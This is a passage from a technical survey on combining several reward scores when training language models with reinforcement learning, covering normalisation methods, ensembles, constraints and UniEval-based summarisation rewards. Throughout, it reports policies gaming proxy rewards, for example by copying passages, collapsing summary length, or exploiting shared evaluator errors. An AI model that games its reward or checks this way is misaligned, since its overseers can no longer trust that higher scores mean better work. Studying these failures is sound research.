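*MO-GRPO* addresses this by subtracting the group's mean from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation before adding the scores together. With the weights from the table, summaries A to D would then get advantages of 1.0, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.0, so B would rank above C. The units of the scores also stop mattering, so putting relevance on a scale from 0 to 100 would not change the advantages.

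Ichihara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained models' translations with those of the starting models. They tested three models on Japanese and two on Chinese. Policies trained with separate normalisation won 68% to 89% of the comparisons, and policies trained with ordinary GRPO won 33% to 66%. The 89% is hard to explain, because that policy's BLEURT and readability scores barely changed during training. GPT-4o-mini must have based its choices partly on something that neither score measures.

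Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same normalisation, then normalise the summed advantages again across the whole training batch so that they do not grow with the number of scores. They argue that ordinary GRPO also loses information. If one of two texts fails two pass/fail tests, GRPO assigns the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other text passes one test or both. With separate normalisation, the advantages double to −1.41 and 1.41 when the other text passes both.

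The table compares the two methods on two tasks. For calls to software tools, the rewards were correctness and format. For AIME, a mathematics competition, they were correctness and staying within 4,000 tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct tool calls | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
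| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, correct on AIME | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, answer too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, correct on AIME | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, answer too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

GDPO did better than GRPO in every row. On AIME, both methods shortened the answers drastically and left the model less accurate than it was before training, but GDPO lost less accuracy. A simpler fix, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, failed on the tool calls because none of that policy's outputs had the correct format.

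Normalisation did not make the policies follow the stated weights either. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and the policies learned it first. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong AIME answers by about one percentage point or less. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked. With that rule, the 7B model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above its starting point, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. A similar rule for a summariser could reward fluency only when consistency is above some threshold.

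*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, has since adopted GDPO. But Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on rewards that a program can compute exactly. A learned evaluator makes errors, and dividing by a small spread magnifies them, as in ordinary GRPO. If the evaluator's typical error is as large as the 0.04 difference in consistency among the four summaries, separate normalisation gives 70% of the weight to what may be noise.

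Normalisation also doesn't stop a reward from counting the same thing twice. *MO-GRPO* has another theorem showing that four independent scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage. If coherence and relevance always rose and fell together, the formula would give 0.82 for each of them and 0.41 for consistency and for fluency. UniEval's coherence and relevance scores overlap less than that, but enough to tilt the reward towards those two qualities.

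### Scores for parts of an answer

A developer can also attach scores to parts of a text. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this for a T5 model that answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in its answers, and the team trained three reward models on their marks:

- The relevance model checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence.
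- The factuality model checks each sentence for claims that are wrong or that the passages do not support.
- The completeness model scores the whole answer for missing information.

The relevance and factuality models returned +1 for a passage without errors and −1 otherwise. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. PPO received each reward at the last token of the text it applied to.

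In the paper's example, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer begins with the false claim that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality, and the whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. An ordinary preference model would return only one score, such as −0.35, at the end of the answer.

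In a human evaluation of 200 questions, this policy made fewer factual and relevance errors and gave more complete answers than a policy trained on overall preferences. Raters were more evenly split on which answer was better overall, preferring this policy's 30.5% of the time and the other's 24.5%, and calling the rest ties.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from having several scores, because the two policies also differed in where the rewards applied and in what the annotators had to judge. The preference model agreed with human choices only 57.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model, so the narrower question may have produced cleaner labels. A separate experiment, which scored only toxicity, suggests that placement matters too. Scoring after each sentence reduced measured toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the whole text received one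 score.

Changing one weight changed the answers a good deal. Here the weights for factuality and completeness stayed the same:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance score | Factuality score | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

A higher weight on relevance produced short, direct answers with more factual errors, probably because the policy quoted less from the passages. Changing the weights can therefore steer the policy's answers, but the training run provides no evidence of which weighting readers would prefer.

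Wu and colleagues also removed the reward models one at a time, which showed that each had kept the policy from exploiting the others. Without the relevance model, the average length rose from 102 to 179 and the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.74, because the policy copied long stretches of the passages. The sum over sentences encourages this, since every additional sentence without a factual error adds 0.5 to the reward. Without the factuality model, the relevance score rose from 0.52 to 0.72, but the share of sentences that passed the factuality check fell from 83% to 64%.

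### Proxy points and changing weights

Another drawback of fixed weights is that each score may stop tracking quality at a different stage of training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures overlap with the line a person wrote, counting synonyms as matches. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts the generated line in the same category as the human one, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

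The team used an average of six other automatic measures instead of human ratings. Three measured overlap with the human line, and three measured the variety and length of the output. They chose this evaluation score so that overoptimisation would occur with both rewards. The experiment can therefore test remedies for overoptimisation, but it can't show how common it is.

They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the value of the reward at the peak its proxy point.

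The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the measurements from all these runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, and these joint values worked better as training targets. This is evidence against tuning each score in isolation, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of correlation, because the team studied only one pair of rewards and did not vary how strongly they were correlated.

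Their best method aims for the proxy points instead of the highest possible scores. It keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring METEOR to equal 0.23 and intent to equal 0.48. A standard way to solve such a problem is to give each requirement a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight, and optimise

−KL + ξ₁(METEOR − 0.23) + ξ₂(intent − 0.48)

Training updates the policy to raise this total and the multipliers to lower it. A multiplier therefore grows while its score is below the target and shrinks once the score is above it. In practice, the program keeps each multiplier between −1 and 1 and gives the KL term a weight of 2 minus the sum of the multipliers.

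Suppose METEOR is at 0.18 and intent at 0.50. METEOR's weight might rise to 0.8 while intent's drops to −0.2, which leaves 1.4 for the KL term. The reward then increases with METEOR, decreases slightly with intent, and strongly penalizes moving away from the starting model. When METEOR passes 0.23, its weight begins to fall as well.

This method achieved a higher final evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights. The team used ten runs to tune the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The constrained policy was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse. A variant that required the scores only to reach their targets did nearly as well, although the intent score drifted past its proxy point. Another variant, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each score,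 did worse, probably because its multipliers oscillated.

All of this requires at least occasional access to a better measure of quality to locate the proxy points. A later version searched for them during a single run, but it still had to query the evaluation score.

Setting a target for the proxy reward may not be enough to keep quality stable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the constrained method on a larger policy, using a single proxy reward and measuring quality with a gold reward model. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Many different texts can have the same proxy score, so the policy can keep changing which texts it produces even when that score stays the same.

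### A minimum over models or over qualities

Taking the lowest score instead of the sum prevents a high score from making up for a low one. The effect depends on whether the scores estimate the same quality or different qualities.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined several estimates of a single quality. They trained five reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

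Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and give another answer 0.49 each. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.50 to 0.49, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.49 to 0.40. The second also scores higher under the variance penalty, because the first answer's variance is 0.04, and subtracting half of that from its mean leaves 0.48, while the second answer has no variance and stays at 0.49. Because all five models estimate the same thing, their disagreement suggests that the 0.9 may be a mistake.

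In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance did not lead to overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimisation when the labels included those errors. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones.

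Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

Taking the minimum over qualities serves another purpose, which is to keep good style from making up for a false claim. The smooth but false summary of the Mill Street bridge story scored 0.20 for consistency and at least 0.85 for the other three qualities, so its minimum is 0.20. The scores disagree because the summary really is fluent and false, not because one of them is wrong. Ryu and colleagues later applied a minimum of this kind to UniEval's scores, along with a method that adjusts conflicting gradients.

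But a minimum over qualities gives little protection against a mistaken score. If the evaluator wrongly gave the false summary 0.92 for consistency, the minimum would rise to 0.85, and the summary would look excellent. The minimum also depends on how the scores are scaled. If an evaluator's relevance scores usually run 0.2 below the others, relevance will nearly always be the minimum, and the policy will learn little about the other three qualities. A developer could guard against both problems by rescaling the scores and using several models for each quality, though this would take more computation.

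### Are more components harder to exploit?

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) make the best case for adding components. They built a reward for a chatbot in steps, starting with the length of the answer. They multiplied this by the share of three-word sequences that were unique, to discourage repetition, and then by the answer's similarity to the question. The final version kept this full reward only for open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, it replaced length and similarity to the question with similarity to a reference answer.

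They trained a policy on each version and measured the Spearman correlation across checkpoints between the reward and a gold reward model's score. They also tested each version on RewardBench, where guessing is right about half the time.

| Reward | Correlation with gold score in training | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | 52.2% |
| Length × lack of repetition | 0.05 | 51.2% |
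| Length × lack of repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 45.4% |
| Separate rule for questions with a definite answer | 0.99 | 59.5% |

The third reward picked the better of two answers on RewardBench less often than guessing would, yet it was a far safer training signal than length alone. Each added component blocked a particular way to raise the reward without improving the answer. Multiplying the scores also helped, and Kim and Seo found that it worked better than adding them. If a policy doubles an answer's length by repeating it, the share of unique sequences roughly halves, so the product stays about the same.

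However, they designed the components around known weaknesses, such as repetition, that a new reward might not share. The gold model was also an imperfect measure of quality. In another set of runs, training directly on its score reduced performance on a collection of other language tasks from 34.9 to 17.3, while training on the final version of their reward left it at 34.9.

An extra component should therefore help when the exploit lowers that component's score and the aggregation rule does not let gains in other scores offset the loss. The relevance model that limited copying in the question-answering experiment met both conditions. Adding readability in the Japanese experiment had the opposite effect, because it gave the policy an incentive to stop writing Japanese that was not obviously present with BLEURT alone.

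The component scores also need to make different errors. Suppose each of three scores overrates a bad text 10% of the time, and a text gets a high reward only if all three are high. If the errors are independent, one bad text in 1,000 gets through. But if half of each score's errors come from a cause that makes all three wrong at once, about 5% of bad texts get through, and adding more scores with the same weakness will not lower that figure. Training raises it, because the policy learns to produce those texts.

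*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because in some cases all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why shared errors persist. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score converges to the one that suits what the members' scores have in common, because averaging cancels independent errors but not a common bias.

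Unfamiliar text is one source of errors that reward models share. Dai and colleagues divided a policy's answers according to whether they contained any token that was very unlikely under the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons when the answers had no such tokens, but in only 58.1% when they did. Answers with such tokens became more common as training went on. Using an ensemble of four reward models did not prevent overoptimisation in the same setting.

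UniEval's four scores are especially vulnerable because they all come from the same T5 model. Neither a weighted sum nor a minimum of those scores would have detected the text that merely claimed to be a good summary. ROUGE-L did detect it, so adding a crude measure with different weaknesses could protect more than adding a fifth score from the same model.

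## UniEval as the reward for training summarisers (2024)

Ryu and colleagues turned UniEval's four scores into a reward. They fine-tuned BART and T5 models on human-written summaries, then trained them further with PPO on 10,000 documents at a time. They used BART as the policy for CNN/DailyMail news stories and BillSum, a collection of US Congress bills, and T5 for BillSum only.

The bills were a harder test for the evaluator too, because Zhong and colleagues had built UniEval's damaged summaries only from news stories. UniEval's relevance score compares the summary with a reference, although Ryu and colleagues contrast UniEval with rewards that rely on reference summaries.

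### Rewarding only the lowest score

In one of their two methods, the reward is the lowest of the four scores, minus the KL penalty. A summary that scores 0.95 for coherence, 0.93 for consistency, 0.85 for fluency and 0.70 for relevance would get a reward of 0.70 before the penalty. Correcting a factual error might raise consistency to 0.99, but the reward would stay at 0.70. A rewrite that raises relevance to 0.74 but lowers coherence to 0.80 would get 0.74, even though the mean of the four scores falls from 0.86 to 0.83.

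The averages reported by Ryu and colleagues suggest that the scores need rescaling, although they argue that this is unnecessary because one model produces all of them. On the news stories, the smaller BART model started with averages of 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for consistency but only 0.70 for relevance. Relevance must therefore have been the lowest score for most summaries, and the policy was probably training on little else. On the bills, the larger BART model's four averages all lay between 0.84 and 0.88, so the dimension with the lowest score would have varied more from one summary to the next.

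### Projecting away conflicting gradients

The other method keeps all four scores and computes a separate gradient for each. A gradient lists how to change every parameter of the policy to improve one score. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means that a small step to improve one score would worsen the other. PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up:

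g_p ← g_p − (g_p · g_q / ‖g_q‖²) g_q

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, and the gradient for consistency is (1, 0) and the gradient for fluency is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Adding them gives (0, 2), a step that does not improve consistency. PCGrad changes the consistency gradient to (0.8, 0.4) and the fluency gradient to (0, 2), and their sum is (0.8, 2.4).

| Step | Effect on consistency | Effect on fluency |
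|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (0, 2) | 0 | 4.0 |
| PCGrad, (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Part of the gain comes from taking a longer step. If both steps had the same length, PCGrad's effects would be about 0.6 and 3.2, so consistency would improve but fluency would be somewhat worse.

With four scores, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) says that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that the importance of the random order suggests removing the "conflicting" part may not always be right. Yu and colleagues themselves say that conflict alone is harmless, since averaging the gradients should then work, but that it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is steeply curved. Ryu and colleagues did not check for these conditions. They used batches of four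 summaries, so some of the conflicts may have been sampling noise.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. It found that simply adding the losses, with ordinary regularisation, matched or beat specialised methods in common supervised and reinforcement learning settings. Ryu and colleagues also tried adding the losses, on the bills with the larger BART model. The mean score rose from 0.864 to 0.878, compared with 0.886 for both of their methods. Adding the losses therefore gave nearly two-thirds of the improvement without using the minimum or PCGrad.

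### Results on bills and news

The table gives UniEval scores on test documents, averaged over three training runs for the rows with reinforcement learning.

| Policy and documents | Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, bills | Fine-tuning only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| | Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
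| | PCGrad | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| T5-base, bills | Fine-tuning only | 0.840 | 0.874 | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.830 |
| | Lowest score | 0.872 | 0.883 | 0.850 | 0.819 | 0.856 |
| | PCGrad | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.858 | 0.836 | 0.866 |
| BART-base, news | Fine-tuning only | 0.963 | 0.952 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.867 |
| | Lowest score | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.894 | 0.734 | 0.885 |
| | PCGrad | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.750 | 0.891 |

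Every score rose on the bills. On the news stories, coherence fell slightly and the two weakest scores improved the most. Neither method is clearly better, because PCGrad's largest lead, 0.010 for T5, is about the size of the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.014 for the minimum and 0.009 for PCGrad). The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a parameter change, mattered more. On the news stories, PCGrad reached 0.891 with Adam but only 0.869 with plain stochastic gradient descent, barely above the starting point.

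Ryu and colleagues point out that BART-large came within 0.018 of GPT-4's mean score of 0.904 on the bills. The comparison favours BART, because only BART was trained on the metric. These results show that PPO can raise UniEval scores on new documents, but they cannot establish that the summaries are better, because UniEval supplied both the reward and the test scores.

With PCGrad, T5 gained 0.036 on the bills, twice as much as BART-base, which had started from a slightly lower mean. The larger gain may partly reflect bias, because UniEval is a T5 model and He and colleagues found that some evaluators favour systems built on the same model as themselves.

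### The summed-reward run

Ryu and colleagues also trained BART-large using the sum of the four scores as the reward. As an outside check, they reported QuestEval and the precision component of BERTScore. QuestEval generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the document, then does the reverse, and combines the two results.

| Training on the bills | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean | QuestEval | BERTScore |
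|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 | 0.424 | 0.904 |
| Summed reward | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 | 0.448 | 0.929 |
| Summed losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.431 | 0.924 |
| Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.435 | 0.924 |
| PCGrad | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 | 0.432 | 0.922 |

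Fluency collapsed while the other three scores rose well above those of any other run. The loss in fluency outweighed these gains, so the total reward fell from 3.46 without training to 3.23.

According to Ryu and colleagues, summing the rewards makes strong dimensions stronger and weak ones weaker. But relevance had the lowest starting score, 0.843, and improved the most, which doesn't fit this account.

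Ryu and colleagues published no summaries from this run and no figures for its separate seeds, so the following explanation is conjecture. The most likely cause may be the KL penalty. PCGrad subtracts the penalty from each of the four scores, so it counts four times in the total, and the summed-loss run presumably did the same. If the summed-reward run subtracted it only once, with the same β, the penalty was four times weaker relative to the scores. Apart from clipping and the value function, adding four losses should otherwise push the policy in much the same direction as adding four rewards. A weaker penalty would also explain why the other three scores rose so far.

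It would not by itself explain why the policy stayed where its reward was lower. Perhaps training overshot to a point where nearly every sampled summary had the same fault. The fluency scores would then all be low, and the differences between them would no longer help the policy recover, though it could still raise the other three scores. Ryu and colleagues warn that the value function may fail to converge in such training. Theirs shared its parameters with the policy, so large errors in predicting the reward could also have disturbed the writing.

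One unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the drop in fluency if the figures are averages over three runs, as they are elsewhere in the paper. Even if fluency had fallen to zero in one run and stayed at 0.864 in the other two, the average would have been 0.576.

Fluency may have collapsed because the policy learned to stop in the middle of a sentence. UniEval averages fluency over sentences, so a summary with one good sentence at 0.90 and one broken sentence at 0.03 would score 0.465. Cutting off the ends of summaries also raised BERTScore's precision in He and colleagues' tests. Alternatively, the policy may have copied fragments such as "SECTION 1. FINDINGS.", which are common in bills. An evaluator trained on news could mark these as disfluent even though they are faithful to the source, in which case some of the collapse would be an error in UniEval's scoring.

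The two outside metrics, QuestEval and BERTScore, both ranked this run first, ahead of the methods that Ryu and colleagues recommend, but they cannot show whether its sentences were broken. If the sentences were broken, neither metric is a good safeguard against that fault, and the other methods' smaller gains on these metrics are weak evidence of better writing. Otherwise, UniEval's fluency score, which was part of the reward in every run, was badly wrong on the policy's output.

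### Half as many words

The trained policies wrote much shorter summaries. These are the averages for the bills:

| Policy | Words | ROUGE-L | Share of summary words found in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 73.2 | 0.336 | 0.890 |
| BART, lowest score | 39.5 | 0.284 | 0.907 |
| BART, PCGrad | 37.0 | 0.276 | 0.898 |
| T5 | 74.6 | 0.365 | 0.945 |
| T5, lowest score | 63.6 | 0.351 | 0.942 |
| T5, PCGrad | 56.0 | 0.340 | 0.939 |

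Ryu and colleagues take the last column, which they call "coverage", as a sign that the short summaries keep the essentials. It doesn't show this, because a two-word summary would score a perfect 1 if both words appeared somewhere in the bill.

The drop in ROUGE-L is ambiguous, because a shorter summary has fewer words to match with the reference. PEGASUS, another summariser, had the highest ROUGE-L (0.431), but its summaries were 193 words long, which Ryu and colleagues consider far too long. The figures give their view some support. With PCGrad, BART's summaries lost 49% of their words but only 18% of their ROUGE-L score, so the removed words had probably matched the references less often than the rest. This doesn't show whether a reader would have missed them.

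The QuestEval results are mixed. For BART-large on the bills, the score rose slightly, from 0.424 to 0.435 with the minimum and 0.432 with PCGrad. On the news stories it fell from 0.594 to about 0.555 with both methods, a drop at least six times the standard deviation between runs. Lost content is a plausible reason, because a summary that leaves out more of the story answers fewer questions about it, but the published score combines that test with the check on the summary's own statements. BERTScore rose by 0.019 on the same stories, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the standard deviations were 0.014 and 0.028 and precision tends to favour shorter summaries.

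Ryu and colleagues present one example, about a man who stole a phone, as an improvement in both content and flow, but the shorter summary omits the fact that made the theft news. The original BART summary, at about 90 words, explains that Scott Stephenson robbed a dying man instead of calling for help, and it breaks off after "The next morning". The PCGrad version has 33 words and a better ending, which no longer breaks off. However, it begins by mentioning "the offence" without having described one, and it doesn't indicate that the victim was dying or even unconscious. It also shortens "a previous court hearing", at which Stephenson failed to appear, to "a previous court".

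Neither of the published summaries of the Federal Forage Fee Act of 1993, one from before training and one from after, mentions fees outside the bill's title. Training raised the relevance score but did not bring the fees into the summary.

Part of the shortening depends on the discount factor, γ, a training setting that reduces the value of later rewards. A reward k tokens away is multiplied by γᵏ. The main experiments used γ = 0.9, so at 20 tokens before the last one, the score given after the last token counts for only 12% of its full value (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

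In the experiments on the bills, a higher γ produced shorter summaries, although discounting alone should have the opposite effect. If a policy can stop now with a score of 0.85 or write ten more words for a score of 0.95, discounting reduces the value of the later score to about 0.33 at the moment of choice, so a lower γ should favour stopping early. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a higher γ gives more weight to the final score, and especially to relevance, which is often the lowest of the four scores and favours summaries without unimportant content. The KL penalty may also explain the result. Each extra token adds a penalty on average, and a higher γ gives those future penalties more weight, which favours stopping early.

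Ryu and colleagues tested neither idea, and they did not measure how γ affects quality. Still, the result means that 37 words is not an estimate of how long a good summary of a bill should be, because changing only γ would give a different length with the same evaluator.

### Ratings by experts and ChatGPT

The best evidence for the two methods comes from human ratings. Ryu and colleagues hired three native English speakers with experience of government documents to rate three summaries of each of ten bills on scales from 0 to 5.

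| Training | Comprehension | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuning only | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| BART, lowest score | 4.73 | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.74 |
| BART, PCGrad | 4.80 | 4.42 | 4.55 | 4.75 |

Comprehension is how easy the summary is to understand, and attribution is how consistent it is with the bill. The improvements were statistically significant, and the experts also preferred the new summaries overall. The experts had no connection with UniEval and used criteria other than the four dimensions in the reward. Their preference rules out the worst possibility, that training had produced nonsense with high scores.

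But no criterion covered missing information. Salience measured whether the summary contained only important content, and conciseness measured whether it was short enough. A one-sentence summary that left out most of a bill could get full marks on both, and it would also be easy to understand. Attribution also favours short summaries, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If each claim is correct 90% of the time, a summary with six independent claims has a 53% chance of containing no errors, and one with three has a 73% chance. The experts' attribution ratings might therefore have risen even if the policy's individual claims had become no more accurate.

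Raters could object to an omission only through their overall preference, and an expert would have had to know the bill well to notice one. With ten bills and three raters, a few cases could also shift the averages a good deal. The ratings do support the conclusion that readers of these bills preferred the shorter summaries to the longer ones, some of which may have contained padding or broken endings like the one in the phone-theft summary.

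ChatGPT rated summaries of the bills on the same four dimensions as UniEval. Its scores rose on all four, with consistency up 11.1% using the minimum and 8.3% using PCGrad. Because ChatGPT did not supply the reward, this is some evidence that the gains were not specific to UniEval. But for relevance, ChatGPT was also asked whether the summary contained "only the important information", so it had no more reason than the experts to penalise omissions.

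*UniSumEval* (2024), a later benchmark for summaries, assesses completeness separately from conciseness and faithfulness. Such ratings would have been a much better test here, as would a comparison with BART summaries cut to the same length at the end of a sentence. If readers liked the shortened BART summaries just as much, most of the benefit would have come from brevity, which needs no reinforcement learning.

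### Other policies trained on several scores

Summaries also shrank with a larger policy and a different algorithm. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on UniEval's scores with GRPO. When UniEval was the only reward, summary length collapsed. They attribute this to GRPO's instability. Their version of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each summary, so each token of a short, successful summary is reinforced more strongly than each token of a long one. Yet BART's summaries had halved in length under PPO, which suggests that UniEval contributes to the shortening. UniEval's overall score also failed He and colleagues' truncation test.

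Song and colleagues added a reward for keeping close to the usual degree of compression:

R = 1 / [1 + (x/16)²]

Here x is the difference between the summary's compression ratio (document length divided by summary length) and the average ratio for human summaries. Suppose that average is 14 and an article has 800 words. A 50-word summary has a ratio of 16, so x is 2 and R is 0.98. A 10-word summary has a ratio of 80, and R drops to about 0.06, which discourages the model from collapsing to extremely short summaries.

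It gives less protection against long summaries, because a compression ratio can't fall below 1 unless the summary is longer than the article. In the same example, copying all 800 words gives an x of 13 and an R of 0.60, while a 25-word summary gets only 0.44. UniEval also gives copied articles high scores. Song and colleagues report that their policy's summaries stayed short, so it evidently did not learn to copy whole articles.

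They also replaced the sum with a product. For each dimension, their method subtracts the lowest score in the GRPO group from the summary's score and adds 0.1, then multiplies the results across dimensions. Suppose the lowest scores in a group are 0.70 for consistency and 0.80 for fluency. A summary that scores 0.90 for consistency and 0.80 for fluency gets 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. One that scores 0.80 and 0.90 gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, although both summaries' scores add up to 1.70. The product favours a summary that is better than the group's worst on every dimension.

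| Documents | Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | None | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| | GRPO, sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| | GRPO, product | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.928 |
| News | None | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| | GRPO, sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| | GRPO, product | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.943 |

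Adding UniEval's scores does not inevitably seriously damage fluency, which helps in interpreting the BART failure. With the sum, fluency rose sharply on the bills and fell by only 0.01 on the news stories. Consistency fell slightly on the bills while the mean rose, a trade-off that a weighted sum permits.

The product reward raised all four scores on both collections, and their mean exceeded GPT-4's. But Song and colleagues judged quality only by UniEval and by a "hypervolume" score that uses the same product formula as the reward. They used neither human readers nor an unrelated evaluator, so we don't know whether anyone would prefer the new summaries.

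An earlier summarisation study, *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, did involve human readers. Its reward combined several automatic measures, with weights fitted to human judgments, and the trained summariser improved on both ROUGE and human assessments. The fitted weights may have helped because they were based on evidence of what readers value, unlike UniEval's equal weights.

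In dialogue, the results depended on the training method. *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models using automatic scores of the impression a conversation makes. PPO hardly changed those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a reinforcement learning loop, raised them by about 0.5 on average. Human raters found the DPO version of one model the most natural. For the other model, they rated both the DPO version and the original above the PPO version.

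## Prompted judges and rubrics become rewards (2023 to 2025)

Zhong and colleagues used 30,000 examples per dimension to train UniEval. By 2023, a developer could get comparable scores from a general language model by describing the dimension in a prompt and asking for a rating. Adding a dimension to such a judge takes only a new description, which is the main reason general models displaced purpose-trained evaluators.

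The switch paid off only once the general models were good enough. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, built the same evaluator on two OpenAI models and compared its scores with the expert ratings in SummEval. With GPT-3.5 it agreed with the experts less than UniEval did, and with GPT-4 it agreed more. The figures are Spearman's rho:

| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
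|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4 with a bare request for scores | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The means are simple averages of the four columns. Liu and colleagues give 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4, which doesn't match their own figures for the dimensions. In the last row, GPT-4 had no definitions or instructions beyond the scale and did slightly worse than UniEval, so the prompt mattered as well as the model.

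### G-Eval's weighted score

A G-Eval prompt introduces the task, defines one dimension and lists the steps for judging it, which the language model writes from the definition. For coherence, the steps are identifying the article's main points, checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order, and choosing a score from 1 to 5. The prompt then gives the article and summary, followed by a blank form where the model fills in the score.

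Liu and colleagues found that judges tend to favour one number, such as 3, and give whole numbers even when asked for decimals. The resulting ties are a problem for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group with identical scores. G-Eval therefore weights each possible rating by its probability:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here are two summaries with invented probabilities:

| Summary | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Most likely rating | Weighted score |
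|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3 | 3.2 |
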